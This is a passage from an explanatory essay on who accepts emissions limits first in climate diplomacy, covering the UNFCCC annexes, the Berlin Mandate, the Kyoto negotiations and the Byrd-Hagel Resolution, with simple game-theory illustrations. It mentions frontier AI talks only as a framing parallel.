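# Who Accepts Limits First: Climate Negotiations from Kyoto to Paris, and Talks on AI

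## What does binding first mean, and why would a country refuse?

In international climate negotiations, governments try to agree how far each will cut its greenhouse gas emissions. Since 1992 they have worked under one treaty, the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change (the Climate Convention). For much of that time, rich and developing countries have disagreed about who should accept limits first. Rich countries had emitted most of the gas, but China, India and other developing countries were going to emit more of it every year, and each side wanted to know what the other would sign before it signed anything costly itself. To bind first is to accept a legally binding limit before a rival has accepted a comparable one. Much the same objection to binding first now comes up in arguments over limits on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given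 time.

### What the Climate Convention asked for

Governments adopted the Convention in May 1992, and it entered into force in March 1994. It is a framework treaty. Depledge (2019) explains in *Pocket Guide to the UNFCCC*, a handbook for new negotiators, that the drafters knew it would not solve climate change and expected later agreements to build on it. By 2019 it had 197 parties, including nearly every country.

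Some of the convention's duties apply to every party. Each must count its emissions, publish the count and draw up a national programme to limit them. Each party largely decides how much work to do, because the convention lets it consider its own "development priorities, objectives and circumstances" (United Nations, 1992). Only the countries listed in Annex I have heavier duties. They must adopt policies to limit emissions and report on the results, with the aim of returning emissions to their 1990 level by the end of the decade.

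Annex I had 36 entries in 1992: the members of the OECD (a group of rich market economies), the European Economic Community, and eleven countries moving from central planning to markets, including Russia and Ukraine. The drafters could have sorted countries by income, past emissions or emissions per person. According to Depledge, they used OECD membership largely because it was simple and spared them from judging whether a given country counted as developed. A shorter list, Annex II, leaves out the ex-communist countries. Those on it must pay what developing countries spend on reporting, and the extra cost of choosing a cleaner option over a dirtier one.

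The Convention does not define "developing country", but in practice the term covers every party outside Annex I, including both South Korea and Chad. The Convention has no rule for moving a country onto the list as it gets richer, though any country may volunteer for the Annex I duties by giving notice, as Kazakhstan did.

This sorting follows the principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities", under which all countries must act, but not equally, and developed countries "should take the lead". The preamble gives the reasons: developed countries had produced the largest share of past and current emissions, emissions per person in developing countries were still low, and the developing countries' share would grow as they met their needs. The United States worked to keep the principle from becoming a legal duty. Depledge attributes even a footnote saying that article titles are only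 there to assist the reader to a wish to play down the title "Principles".

The treaty also provides that how far developing countries carry out their commitments "will depend on" whether developed countries deliver the money and technology they promised. So in 1992 governments had already decided that rich countries would go first, at least for aims and reports.

Developing countries defend that answer largely as a bloc, the G-77 and China, which dates from UN trade talks in 1964. A membership list from the treaty's secretariat (UNFCCC, 2025) includes 136 parties, one of which attends by the bloc's permission. The country chairing the bloc often speaks for all of them. But the members include low-lying islands and oil exporters, and UNFCCC's *Party Groupings* notes that individual countries and smaller groups also speak for themselves because their interests differ.

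### An aim and a binding target

Annex I countries had a legal duty to adopt policies and to report, but not to meet the target of 1990 emissions levels, which is why Depledge calls it a "quasi" target. Collectively they did meet it, with emissions in 2000 more than 6% below 1990. This was due in large part to the collapse of the Eastern European and ex-Soviet economies, which offset rising emissions in many of the other countries. Since a country can meet such a target without trying and breaks no law by missing it, a rival learns very little from it.

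By 1996 American officials were making a similar complaint. *Global Climate Change*, a briefing for the US Congress (Morrissey 1996), reports that the State Department wanted legally binding targets to get away from "rhetorical, empty pledges". Australia and New Zealand worried that nobody had properly defined "legally binding".

The change shows in the wording of the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty built on the Convention. In the text on Overheid.nl, the Dutch government's website, Annex I countries "shall, individually or jointly, ensure" that their emissions stay within fixed amounts. "Shall" is perhaps weaker than it sounds. No world government can take a state to court and lock up its leader, as CORE Econ's textbook chapter *Modelling the global climate change problem* points out, and a party to the Climate Convention can leave on a year's notice after the first three years. Still, international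 law requires states to perform their treaties in good faith, so a country that misses a binding target has broken a legal promise. *Combating climate change with matching-commitment agreements*, a modelling paper, argues that this makes countries more likely to keep their word.

### Three reasons for not going first

A country that limits its emissions raises costs for its own industry, and a rival without limits can take its business. Morrissey records that by 1996 members of Congress were raising this competitiveness concern, saying that different commitments for different countries could put the United States at a disadvantage in world markets.

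Carbon leakage is the environmental side of the same worry: limits in some countries cause emissions to rise in countries without them. The *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) of the IPCC, the UN's climate science panel, defines leakage as the increase in emissions outside the countries that act, divided by the reduction inside them. If a group of countries cuts 100 million tonnes and emissions elsewhere rise by 15 million as a result, leakage is 15%. Leakage can happen when production moves to places with laxer rules. It can also happen even if no factory moves, because countries that burn less fuel push down its world price and others then burn more. The definition alone gives no reason to think leakage is large, and its actual size has to be measured.

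A country may also refuse to bind itself first to preserve its bargaining power, since a limit it has already accepted cannot be traded later for a rival's. CORE Econ models the problem as a game of chicken. Each country would most like the other to cut emissions alone, and the worst outcome for both is that neither cuts. If one country could guarantee that it would never cut, the other would have to, whereas a country that binds itself to cutting first lets its rival avoid doing so. This argument is theoretical, and the motive is harder to document than the other two because a government holding back for this reason would be unlikely to announce it.

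The last reason is unfairness, and both sides use it. Developing countries can point to the Convention's preamble. On the American side, the R Street Institute's *Low Energy Fridays*, a commentary from a free-market think tank, attributes Republican reluctance about UN climate talks to many participants' belief that the United States should act while other countries need not share the same burden because their past or per-person emissions are lower. In 2021, according to CORE Econ, China produced 31% of the world's carbon emissions, and the United States produced 44% as much as China. Per person, China emitted 55% as much as the United States, and India 13%. China therefore looks like the country that should move if emissions are counted in total, but the United States does if they are counted per person.

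### One example in three versions

Whether it makes sense to wait depends on what a country loses by cutting emissions and who gains from the cut. In a simple example, two countries, A and B, can each cut their emissions or not. The numbers below are invented, and each one is a total of everything a country cares about.

| | Free-rider pattern | Assurance pattern | Own-interest pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
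| Cost of a cut to the country that makes it | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| Benefit | 4 to each country from each cut | nothing from one cut, 10 to each country from two | 4 to each country from each cut |
| Both cut | A 2, B 2 | A 4, B 4 | A 5, B 5 |
| Only A cuts | A −2, B 4 | A −6, B 0 | A 1, B 4 |
| Neither cuts | A 0, B 0 | A 0, B 0 | A 0, B 0 |
| B's best reply once A has bound itself | stay out (4 beats 2) | cut (4 beats 0) | cut (5 beats 4) |

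In the free-rider pattern, which game theorists call the prisoner's dilemma, a cut costs a country 6 and brings it only 4, because the other 4 goes abroad. If B cuts, A gets 2 by cutting and 4 by staying out. If B does not cut, A gets −2 by cutting and 0 by staying out. Staying out is better for A either way, and the same is true for B, so both end up with 0 when they could have had 2. Binding first does not help A, because B still gets 4 by staying out and only 2 by cutting, so B stays out and A is left with −2. Leakage makes this worse. If a quarter of A's cut leaked away, it would bring each country 3 instead of 4, and A would be left with −3.

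But A has another option, a conditional commitment, which is a promise to accept a limit if a named rival does the same. If A binds itself to cut only if B cuts, B can no longer get 4 by refusing while A cuts. B now gets 2 if it cuts and 0 if it refuses, so it cuts. This works only if the promise is binding. In the model in *Combating climate change with matching-commitment agreements*, promises to match each other's cuts become "cheap talk" once both countries are free to go back on them, and emissions stay where they were. A government whose only objection is that its rival is still free to pollute should be willing to sign on conditional terms. If it refuses them, it probably has some other objection.

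In the assurance pattern, a lone cutter also loses, but nobody wants to free-ride. If B cuts, A gets 4 by joining in and 0 by staying out. Bruns (2018), in *From Tragedy to Win-win*, uses the old image of two rowers with an oar each, in a boat that moves only if both row. Each country may still hold back because it doubts that the other will cut. Suppose both must choose without seeing the other's choice, and A thinks B will cut with probability p. Cutting then brings A 4p − 6(1 − p) on average, which is more than zero only if p is above 0.6. If each country is only 50% sure of the other, neither cuts, even though both would rather cut together. A can remove this doubt by visibly binding itself to cut. B then gets 4 by cutting and 0 by staying out, so it cuts too.

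Climate change could have this shape if warming past some threshold, say 2°C, would bring catastrophe, and the world could stay below it only if all the big emitters acted. *Collapse, social tipping dynamics, and framing climate change* presents this case and a problem with it. Work by Barrett and Dannenberg shows that when countries are unsure where the threshold lies, the situation reverts to a prisoner's dilemma, and people in their experiments were then unlikely to cooperate. So A's gamble is safe only if B sees the move, believes it and sees the same danger.

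In the own-interest pattern, a cut costs 3 and brings the cutter 4. A does not need B's consent, because it gains 1 by cutting whether B stays out (1 against 0) or cuts (5 against 4). If A still does not cut, the obstacle is domestic. For instance, the 3 may fall on coal companies and their workers while the 4 is spread thinly over everyone else. DeCanio and Fremstad (2013), in *Game theory and climate diplomacy*, suggest that the 1987 Montreal Protocol, which phased out ozone-destroying chemicals, may have succeeded because the damage was serious enough for major countries to gain by acting whatever others did. They doubt that climate is like this, since twenty years of talks should have produced an agreement if it were so easy. That inference seems too quick, because their model treats each government as a single decision-maker and so leaves out countries that would gain from a cut but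 are prevented from making it by domestic conflict.

Bruns shows how changes in payoffs can turn one pattern into another. If a country in the free-rider pattern is charged 3 for staying out while the other cuts, perhaps through a tariff, B gets 1 instead of 4 by staying out and 2 by cutting, so the two countries have an assurance problem. If instead the cost of a cut falls from 6 to 3, the free-rider pattern becomes the own-interest pattern. This gives a country that goes first one way to gain. The IPCC notes that what some regions learn under limits can influence technology choices elsewhere. If A's early cut at a cost of 6 made clean technology so cheap that B could cut for 3, B would cut for its own sake, and A would finish with 2 instead of −2.

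Disputes over fairness can delay or prevent cuts in any of the patterns. In the assurance pattern, two cuts cost a total of 12, and an even split leaves each country with 4. B might say that A caused the problem and should pay 9 of the 12, leaving A with 1 and B with 7. Either split is better for both countries than doing nothing, but they can argue for years over which to choose while nobody cuts. In the free-rider pattern, a country can turn down a conditional deal worth 2 because it thinks its rival owes it more. Even in the own-interest pattern, a country may hold back a cut that would pay for itself, hoping that someone richer will fund it.

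Turkey had a dispute of this kind. As an OECD member, it was listed in both annexes in 1992, among the countries that must lead and pay. It protested that it was at an earlier stage of development than the others, with lower past and per-person emissions, and it refused to sign or ratify the Convention. According to Depledge, the parties agreed in 2001 to remove it from Annex II and recognise its special circumstances within Annex I. That change to its own listing, which put no new limit on any other country, persuaded Turkey to join.

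## Why did the Kyoto Protocol set limits only for rich countries?

Turkey was trying to get off Annex I, the list of countries that had to lead, and most developing countries wanted to make sure that nobody could add them to it. They succeeded in Berlin in April 1995, before governments had negotiated any targets for what became the Kyoto Protocol. Governments agreed to write stronger duties for the Annex I countries and to add none for the rest. At the Kyoto conference in December 1997, one proposal would have promised binding limits for developing countries later on, and another would have let them volunteer for limits, but the conference adopted neither.

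### The Berlin Mandate

At their first conference, in Berlin, the parties to the Climate Convention had to review whether Annex I countries' aim of returning to 1990 emissions by 2000 was enough. The rich countries themselves agreed that it was not. It was harder to agree on who else should do more. The Alliance of Small Island States had submitted a draft protocol that would require Annex I countries to cut carbon dioxide emissions to 20% below 1990 levels by 2005, with no new commitments for developing countries. Germany had circulated a paper proposing different duties for different categories of developing country.

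The Earth Negotiations Bulletin, a reporting service that covers UN environmental talks, recorded the opening positions in its *Summary of the First Conference of the Parties for the Framework Convention* (1995). New Zealand wanted developed countries and the highest-emitting developing countries to lead the cuts. Australia wanted a protocol that did not limit action to one group of countries. China's delegate rejected any new categories of country, and India's delegate wanted commitments for Annex I countries only.

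The G-77 could not agree on a text of its own. T. P. Sreenivasan (2005), who led India's officials in Berlin, recalls a three-way split in his memoir *Europe's rising star*. Oil exporters wanted no reduction in fossil fuel use, the small islands wanted immediate cuts, and a large middle group wanted new limits for industrialised countries alone. (Sreenivasan remembers the islands demanding cuts from every country, which does not match the draft protocol they had submitted.) India called a separate meeting without the oil exporters, and on the first Saturday evening it presented a draft on behalf of 72 developing countries. By Sunday afternoon delegates had agreed to negotiate from that draft. India, which had previously opposed negotiating any protocol, now wanted one that would bind only other countries.

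Angela Merkel, then Germany's environment minister, presided over the conference. Sreenivasan told her that the group would make no concession on commitments for developing countries but could accept joint implementation, under which a rich country pays for a project that cuts emissions abroad and counts the reduction towards its own target. On the last night Merkel put ministers from developing countries in one room and those from OECD countries in another, and went back and forth between them until they agreed at six in the morning. They accepted joint implementation only as a pilot phase, in which nobody could claim credit for the reductions.

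The resulting decision, which Morrissey reprints in full, launched negotiations on a protocol or another legal instrument, to finish in 1997. The talks would set numerical limits, with dates, for Annex I countries. They would "not introduce any new commitments for Parties not included in Annex I", but only reaffirm the general duties that every party already had.

The American delegation seemed pleased with this decision and proposed calling it the Berlin Mandate, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 28 March* (1995). Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Venezuela, all oil exporters, entered formal reservations. Morrissey reports that by the following year critics in Washington were calling the mandate flawed because it kept different commitments for different countries. Some also objected that the process would do nothing to move developing countries into Annex I as their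 economies grew. But the clause covered only this round of talks, and much of the quarrel in Kyoto was about what would happen afterwards.

### The developing countries' case

The mandate repeats the Convention's reasons for asking developed countries to lead, which are based on past emissions and emissions per person. In the mid-1990s, burning fossil fuels released roughly 20 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year per person in the United States and about 9 in the European Union, but under 3 in China and under 1 in India. The United States accounted for around 30% of all fossil-fuel emissions since the mid-nineteenth century and the EU's members for about a quarter, compared with about 7% for China and 2% for India.

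India's negotiators concluded that industrialised countries had to start cutting emissions to make room for developing countries to emit more, as Down To Earth's *Despite Third World pressures, the Northern countries refused self-restraint* explains. Tanzania, which spoke for the G-77 in Kyoto, added that because emissions do their damage after a delay, the countries whose emissions had built up over the longest period should act first.

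Brazil went further and proposed a formula that would set each country's target according to its responsibility for climate change, measured by its effect on global temperature. The Kyoto conference sent the proposal to a technical body for study, keeping it out of the protocol.

The other argument for limiting only rich countries was that they had not kept the promises they had already made. In 1995 the Earth Negotiations Bulletin judged that most Annex I countries, except the Netherlands and the Czech Republic, were not on course to meet their existing commitments. In a July 1996 declaration, which Morrissey also reprints, ministers accepted that many Annex I countries needed to make additional efforts to return to 1990 levels by 2000. The group did collectively meet that aim, but a delegate in 1997 could not have counted on it. In the run-up to the final deal, the United States was offering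 to stabilise its emissions at 1990 levels, which it was already supposed to aim for by 2000 under the Convention.

This argument strongly supports rich countries going first, but it gives less support for refusing to discuss what should come next. China already had the second-highest annual emissions, and the countries outside Annex I included South Korea and Mexico, which had recently joined the OECD. Even the EU, which defended the Berlin bargain, pointed out that, according to the IPCC, significantly reducing emissions would need efforts from both groups.

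### New Zealand's double conditionality

American officials had been trying to reopen the question since 1996. One of their proposals called for governments to adopt binding provisions by 2005 that would give every country a numerical obligation, with a mechanism to apply further obligations automatically according to agreed criteria. Delegates called this subject "evolution". *Tracing the Origins of the Kyoto Protocol* (Depledge, 2000), an article-by-article history written for the Convention's secretariat, records that Raúl Estrada-Oyuela, the Argentine diplomat who chaired the negotiations, kept the subject out of the working sessions because it was so controversial. He considered it outside the Berlin Mandate but told delegates at the Kyoto conference that they could take it up if they wished.

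In October 1997, after the US Senate had voted against any agreement that limited only developed countries, President Clinton called for "meaningful participation" by developing countries. US commitments again depended on what developing countries would do. The G-77 responded by avoiding anything that could be seen as a new commitment.

On 5 December, New Zealand's delegate said that voters in Annex I countries needed an assurance that developing countries would accept binding limits in a third commitment period, the third multi-year span over which the protocol would count emissions. The proposal was called "double conditionality" because it had two conditions. Rich countries needed an early agreement on these future limits, and developing countries would not have to honour that agreement if rich countries failed to carry out their Kyoto commitments.

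Under the accompanying draft, talks would start in 1998 and finish by 2002, and the resulting limits would apply after about 2014. The least developed countries would be exempt. Other countries would join according to their level of development, and Annex I countries would accept further limits.

In principle, this answered the complaint about broken promises, because no developing country would have had to limit its emissions until it had seen whether the rich countries met their commitments. But it would have had to negotiate its own limit by 2002, long before it could see that. Someone would also have had to decide whether the rich countries had complied, and the protocol adopted a few days later left the procedures for dealing with non-compliance to a future meeting. On 5 December the rich countries did not even have Kyoto commitments to meet, because Estrada did not put national targets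 before the full committee until 9 December.

The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Daily report for 5 December 1997* (1997) lists Hungary, the United States, Canada, the EU, Poland, Slovenia, Australia, Switzerland and Japan as supporters. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 1–11 December 1997* (1997), published after the conference, leaves out the EU and Hungary. On the EU, the later list fits better with its delegate's statement in the debate that the Berlin Mandate ruled out new commitments for developing countries and that developed countries must lead by accepting binding limits in Kyoto. The EU instead suggested a review under the Convention, aimed at further commitments for all parties. It had much the same goal as New Zealand, but it did not make its own next step depend on a promise from the G-77.

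The G-77's speaker replied that emissions per person in developing countries were low, that their priorities were economic and social development, and that this was the time to strengthen the commitments of developed countries. The speech ended with the word "no." Thirty-two countries supported it by name, as did South Africa on behalf of the southern African states. India objected to losing a fair share of the room to grow. China's delegate brought up the rich countries' record on their existing commitments. Brazil's delegate said one developed country had in effect told them "if you don't deliver, we won't deliver", and answered, "until you deliver, we don't discuss."

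The supporters tried to make the request sound smaller. Japan's delegate said that participation would mean limiting the growth of emissions rather than reducing them. The American delegate said that targets could differ with each country's responsibility and means, and the Canadian delegate said that taking turns had worked under other agreements. The G-77 still wanted the proposal dropped and said that, as a matter of principle, it would not join even a small group to discuss it. The conference's president promised to consult, and the formal sessions never returned to the subject.

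People at the talks disagreed about why New Zealand had made its proposal. Some thought the issue had to be raised sooner or later, while others thought the timing was disruptive. Another theory was that the proposal was meant to make voluntary limits look mild by comparison. The strongest criticism that the Earth Negotiations Bulletin reported was that New Zealand had broken its own sequence, since rich countries had to set their targets first if poor countries were to follow them.

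Brazil's reply was stricter than a conditional commitment, in which countries agree on terms first and act later. Brazil wanted rich countries to act before any talk of terms. This protected developing countries from being held to a bad bargain, but it also meant that rich-country governments could not give their voters a date, or even a test, for when developing countries would start to act.

### The article for volunteers

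A draft article would have let individual developing countries accept limits without obliging any of them to do so. The idea came from the small island states, and according to Depledge, Estrada recalled that the G-77 had originally supported it.

The Convention already let a country volunteer for Annex I duties, but Estrada thought this option was useless to most developing countries because a volunteer would have had to aim to return to its 1990 emissions by 2000. For a fast-growing economy, that could mean a steep cut within a few years. He therefore wrote a new text that let a volunteer propose a different level and date. To avoid creating another list of countries, he called the volunteers "Parties acting under Article 10".

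The rich countries' enthusiasm hurt the article's chances. At the October session the EU suggested that it might suit new OECD members such as Mexico and South Korea, and both objected to being singled out. On 3 December the EU proposed that volunteers should describe their policies in detail and that other parties should vote on whether to accept them. Estrada said this was the best way to "kill" the article. Tuiloma Neroni Slade of Samoa, who chaired the islands' alliance, said the group had made its proposal before the talk of "graduation" began, which meant moving developing countries into the group with limits. He said others had used the proposal in ways the islands never intended.

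Mexico's delegate then tried to find a compromise. On the evening of 5 December, a few hours after the G-77 had rejected New Zealand's proposal, the delegate reported that negotiating on the existing text or any other seemed impossible, and that the day's debate had made the status of the issue clear. If New Zealand had meant its proposal to make volunteering look harmless, it had the opposite effect.

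Voluntary commitments for developing countries came up for decision on the last night of the Kyoto talks. President Clinton spent the final day telephoning leaders of developing countries to press for these "voluntary" commitments, according to The Irish Times' *Final day marked by frustration, rumours*. The newspaper described the G-77 as deeply divided, with China insisting that no other developing country should make such a commitment either, at least until rich countries had cut their emissions.

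The committee began going through the text at about one in the morning on 11 December. Before it reached the article on voluntary limits, it spent a long time debating emissions trading, which would let countries with limits buy and sell parts of their allowances. China moved to delete the trading paragraphs, with support from India and seven others. Estrada warned that delegates might be about to "blow up" the whole agreement, suspended the meeting, and came back with a short article that permitted trading but left the rules for later. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin interpreted this as a clever tactic by India and China, which delayed trading and also exhausted the supporters of the voluntary article. It may have been, but India also had a substantive objection to trading, because it wanted the allowances divided equitably before anyone started selling them.

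When the committee turned to the article on voluntary commitments, eleven countries called for its deletion. Five belonged to OPEC, the oil exporters' group, including Saudi Arabia and Kuwait. The others included Brazil, Egypt and Bangladesh. India's delegate said the article would create a category of countries that did not exist in the Convention. China's delegate argued that the commitments were voluntary only in name, because they would fix a level of emissions, and that they endangered the status of any country that joined. Uganda's delegate said that voluntary commitments would no longer be voluntary years later.

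Samoa's delegate, speaking for about three dozen countries, answered that the article was entirely voluntary and imposed nothing new. South Korea's delegate agreed that a country could take a target under it without creating commitments for others. The American delegate said that a volunteer's target could allow for growth. Argentina, with British support, proposed an amendment forbidding discrimination against developing countries that did not volunteer, and Mexico wanted volunteers to have full access to trading without risking fines. Grenada, Micronesia, Israel, Hungary, Russia and Japan also supported the article, and the Philippines supported the idea behind it.

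Depledge counts 14 speeches broadly against the article and 13 broadly for it. All 14 opponents came from outside Annex I, but so did eight of the 13 supporters, one of whom spoke for the islands as a group. Estrada said it was too late for amendments, declared there was no consensus and deleted the article. Around 8:15 that morning, Argentina's delegate tried to revive the subject. Estrada replied that this was the wrong forum, and the delegate said the matter was not closed for Argentina.

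The article that would have let countries volunteer for limits needed consensus, not just a majority, because the parties had never agreed on a voting rule. This was partly because oil exporters had insisted in Berlin that every protocol should need consensus. In Kyoto, the EU withdrew a proposal to allow adoption by a three-quarters majority. Still, Estrada, as chair, had some freedom in deciding what counted as consensus. He found a way to keep emissions trading over strong objections, because certain rich countries would not accept significant limits without it. No country's signature depended in the same way on the article about voluntary limits.

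### Why a voluntary clause looked like a trap

The draft itself obliged nobody to do anything, but its opponents judged it alongside the rich countries' other requests. The United States had proposed numerical obligations for every country, Clinton had made developing-country participation part of the American position, and New Zealand had just asked for a date. At the opening of the conference, the G-77's speaker had complained of threats to aid if developing countries refused to accept a process for extending commitments after Kyoto. So a government could reasonably expect that once a few countries had volunteered, donors would ask the others why they had not.

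The American delegate told the conference that countries volunteering for limits could also gain new resources and technology through emissions trading. That would encourage willing countries to join, but it would also penalize those that stayed out, especially if they were competing with volunteers for the same investment. Argentina's amendment was meant to address this fear, which suggests that the article's supporters did not think it absurd.

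A developing country that volunteered for a limit could also have been held to low emissions per person. The protocol based rich countries' allowances on their past emissions, so a country that had polluted more in 1990 received more. Suppose India had volunteered for a limit 50% above its emissions in the mid-1990s. Even with no population growth, that would have allowed it less than 1.5 tonnes of carbon dioxide per person, at a time when Americans were emitting about 20. A growth target that seemed generous could therefore have written very unequal limits into law, and a country that had accepted one would have struggled to argue later for equal shares per person.

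These worries best explain the positions of India, Uganda and Bangladesh. They explain much less about Saudi Arabia or Kuwait, which stood to lose oil sales from limits anywhere and had resisted the whole negotiation since Berlin. China had its own reason to care whether others volunteered, because each country that did would have made China's refusal more conspicuous. The small island states emitted almost nothing and were threatened by rising seas, so they had good reason to want more countries under limits. To stay united on this point, the bloc had to side with its largest emitters and its oil exporters against some of its most vulnerable members.

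### What the conference adopted

The Kyoto Protocol, adopted on 11 December, commits Annex I countries to cut their combined emissions of six greenhouse gases by at least 5% from 1990 levels over 2008 to 2012. The national targets add up to a cut of 5.2%. An almost final draft gave the figure as 6%, until Tuvalu's delegate pointed out that the figures in the annex did not add up to that.

Each target is a budget for the five years from 2008 to 2012. A country that emitted 100 million tonnes in 1990 and has to cut by 8% may emit 460 million tonnes (five times 92 million) over the period, divided among the years as it likes.

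| Change from 1990 emissions | Chair's draft, 9 December | Adopted, 11 December |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | −8% | −8% |
| United States | −5% | −7% |
| Japan | −4.5% | −6% |
| Russia | −5% | 0 |
| Australia | +5% | +8% |
| Iceland | +10% | +10% |

The two columns are not strictly comparable, since the earlier draft covered only three gases, but they show how much bargaining there was in the last two days. The numbers were set without a formula, and according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, each country's willingness to declare a figure counted most. The rich countries were also watching one another as closely as they watched China. The EU had proposed a 15% cut for developed countries but had never offered to make it alone, and it settled for 8%. When an American negotiator discovered that Japan had agreed to a lower target than Washington expected, he or she rushed down the aisle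 to demand an explanation from Estrada.

Russia's target required no cut from 1990, although its emissions had since fallen when its economy collapsed. Samoa's delegate warned that countries already below their 1990 levels could sell the difference as if it were a new reduction, a practice known as trading "hot air".

The protocol repeats developing countries' general duties to report on emissions and run national programmes, and states that these add no new commitments. It also creates the Clean Development Mechanism, which began as a Brazilian proposal to fine rich countries for missing their targets and put the money into a fund for projects in developing countries. American negotiators took up the idea and, with Brazil, replaced the fines with a system in which a rich country, or a company from one, pays for a project that reduces emissions in a developing country. Independent bodies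 certify the reduction, and the rich country counts it towards its own target.

The mechanism is meant to make the targets cheaper to meet while bringing investment to the developing country. It does not lower global emissions below what the targets allow. If a project in India saves a million tonnes, the country that buys the credits may emit a million tonnes more at home. The protocol therefore requires each reduction to be additional, meaning that it would not have happened without the project. If the savings in India would have happened anyway, the credits allow an extra million tonnes of emissions with nothing to offset them. Part of the proceeds goes towards helping vulnerable countries adapt to climate change.

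One observer told the Earth Negotiations Bulletin that this was the focus of the biggest trade-off in the negotiations. The trade-off closely resembles the deal Sreenivasan had offered Merkel in Berlin, in which rich countries could do some of their cutting abroad and developing countries had no limits. This time, the rich countries also got the credits. Brazil, which had strongly opposed joint implementation in 1995, could support the new mechanism because a host country chose its projects one at a time and accepted no ceiling on its total emissions. Developing countries that did want a ceiling still had only the Convention's old procedure for joining Annex I, which Estrada had already found unworkable for most of them.

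## What did the Byrd-Hagel Resolution demand, and did it keep the United States out of Kyoto?

In July 1997, the US Senate voted 95 to 0 to demand that any limits on America's emissions come with limits on developing countries' emissions in the same period. The resolution was named after Robert Byrd, a Democrat from the coal state of West Virginia, and Chuck Hagel, a Republican from Nebraska. The Kyoto conference set the period for America's limits at 2008 to 2012. The protocol would not have met the Senate's condition even if developing countries had accepted everything New Zealand asked of them in Kyoto, because those limits would have applied only after about 2014. The United States signed the protocol but never ratified it, and President George W. Bush cited the Senate vote when he rejected the protocol in 2001. Kyoto as written had almost no chance in the Senate, but it is harder to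 say whether a promise from China would have saved it, because many of the 95 senators had other objections.

### The two conditions

The Byrd-Hagel Resolution, the U.S. Senate's *S. Res. 98* (1997), set two conditions for signing any climate agreement in Kyoto "or thereafter". First, the United States should not sign an agreement that would "mandate new commitments to limit or reduce greenhouse gas emissions" for Annex I countries unless it also contained "new specific scheduled commitments" for developing countries "within the same compliance period". Second, the agreement must not cause "serious harm to the economy of the United States". An agreement had to meet both conditions, so even a treaty that bound China could fail if it would seriously harm the U.S. economy.

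The Senate justified the first condition in the preamble, saying that developing countries' emissions could overtake those of the United States and other OECD countries as early as 2015, so exempting them, as the Berlin Mandate had, was "environmentally flawed". Senators also wanted any treaty sent to them to come with an explanation of the laws it would require and a detailed estimate of its costs.

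The resolution does not specify how large the developing countries' commitments must be or whether Chad must make one as well as China, and it does not define serious harm. It is also not a conditional commitment, because it describes the treaties the United States should refuse but does not oblige any senator to vote for a treaty that meets both conditions.

### Why an advisory vote mattered

The resolution was a "sense of the Senate", an opinion without legal force. The president decides what American negotiators may offer and whether to sign the resulting agreement. But under the Constitution, a president can make a treaty only if two thirds of the senators present consent. If all 100 vote, a treaty needs 67 votes, so 34 senators can block it.

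To ratify a protocol that broke the resolution's conditions, the administration would have had to change the minds of at least 67 senators, according to the interview study *Why the United States did not become a party to the Kyoto Protocol* (Hovi, Sprinz and Bang, 2010). Five senators missed the vote on the resolution, so 62 might have been enough. Even after ratification, Congress would have had to pass laws to cut emissions, and major bills often need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, which a minority can use to hold up a vote.

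Senators wanted to speak early because they felt the administration had ignored them in 1995, when it agreed to the Berlin Mandate against the advice of several lawmakers. Byrd also argued that a clear statement would help American negotiators. The economist Thomas Schelling had argued in 1960 that a negotiator whose legislature will accept very little can sometimes get better terms, since the other side knows the alternative may be no deal. The danger is that the other side takes the constraint for a bluff.

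### What the senators thought they were voting for

The Senate debated the resolution for two hours on the morning of 25 July, a few days before climate talks resumed in Bonn. Every speaker supported it, but the Congressional Record transcript, *Expressing Sense of Senate Regarding U.N. Framework Convention on Climate Change* (1997), shows that they had very different treaties in mind, and that some had no treaty in mind at all.

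Byrd accepted that people were probably warming the planet and thought the evidence strong enough to justify acting at once. He called the exemption for developing countries a "fundamental blunder". Yet he said targets for China and Mexico should depend on their level of development and could start out "relatively modest", rather than match those of the United States. He was strict only about timing, insisting that developing countries accept binding targets in Kyoto and begin when rich countries began. He called a promise to negotiate later "simply unacceptable".

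John Kerry, a Massachusetts Democrat, had not sponsored the resolution, because he worried about the words "same compliance period". After talks with Byrd's staff, he told the Senate that he now understood them to allow a country that lacked the money or technology five years or longer to reach a goal, provided it was making an honest effort. Joseph Lieberman, a Connecticut Democrat, read the phrase even more loosely, saying that rich countries could start cutting first as long as the others committed to start before the period ended. Under Kyoto's dates, that reading would have let India start in 2012.

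Kerry said that nothing in the resolution was inconsistent with the Berlin Mandate. Byrd replied that the inconsistency was intentional, and Kerry corrected himself a minute later. Kerry had an amendment ready but did not offer it, so the disputed wording did not change.

Hagel objected first to the science, saying that scientists had "not even come close" to establishing that there was a problem. When Kerry brought up emissions trading, which the resolution does not mention, Hagel said he opposed it in any form. Byrd then told Kerry that buying credits from Russia was a tool negotiators might explore. The resolution's two main sponsors therefore disagreed about emissions trading, which became one of America's main demands in Kyoto.

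Kerry described the sponsors as a "strange hybrid", and some supporters wanted no binding treaty at all. Jon Kyl, an Arizona Republican, thought the United States should never accept legally binding limits and presumed that many of his allies agreed. He complained that the wording would let developing countries keep to the same timetable with easy targets, which was roughly what Byrd was offering them. James Inhofe, an Oklahoma Republican, said he would vote for the resolution and oppose the treaty whatever happened.

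The administration did not fight the resolution. Max Baucus, a Montana Democrat, recalled that Timothy Wirth, the State Department official in charge of climate policy, had called it "largely on the button". That probably made it easier for senators who wanted a treaty to vote yes, and voting no would have looked like voting to exempt China. So the 95 votes show wide agreement that developing countries should have limits too, but not how many senators would have accepted limits for the United States.

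### The cost estimates

Senators had many figures for the second condition, most of them based on the assumption that the treaty would require the United States to return its emissions to 1990 levels by about 2010.

| Who produced the estimate | What it predicted | Who cited it |
|---|---|---|
| Charles River Associates, an economic modelling firm | Growth lower by 1% a year, rising to 3% | Hagel |
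| DRI/McGraw Hill, an economic forecasting firm | GDP lower by 2% to 3% annually | Mitch McConnell (Republican, Kentucky) |
| AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions | 1.25 to 1.5 million jobs lost | Hagel, McConnell and Craig Thomas (Republican, Wyoming) |
| Argonne National Laboratory, for the Department of Energy | 200,000 jobs lost in chemicals and 100,000 in steel; all primary aluminium plants could close by 2010 | Frank Murkowski (Republican, Alaska) |
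| Unnamed "preliminary estimates" | Up to 600,000 jobs lost each year | Wendell Ford (Democrat, Kentucky) |

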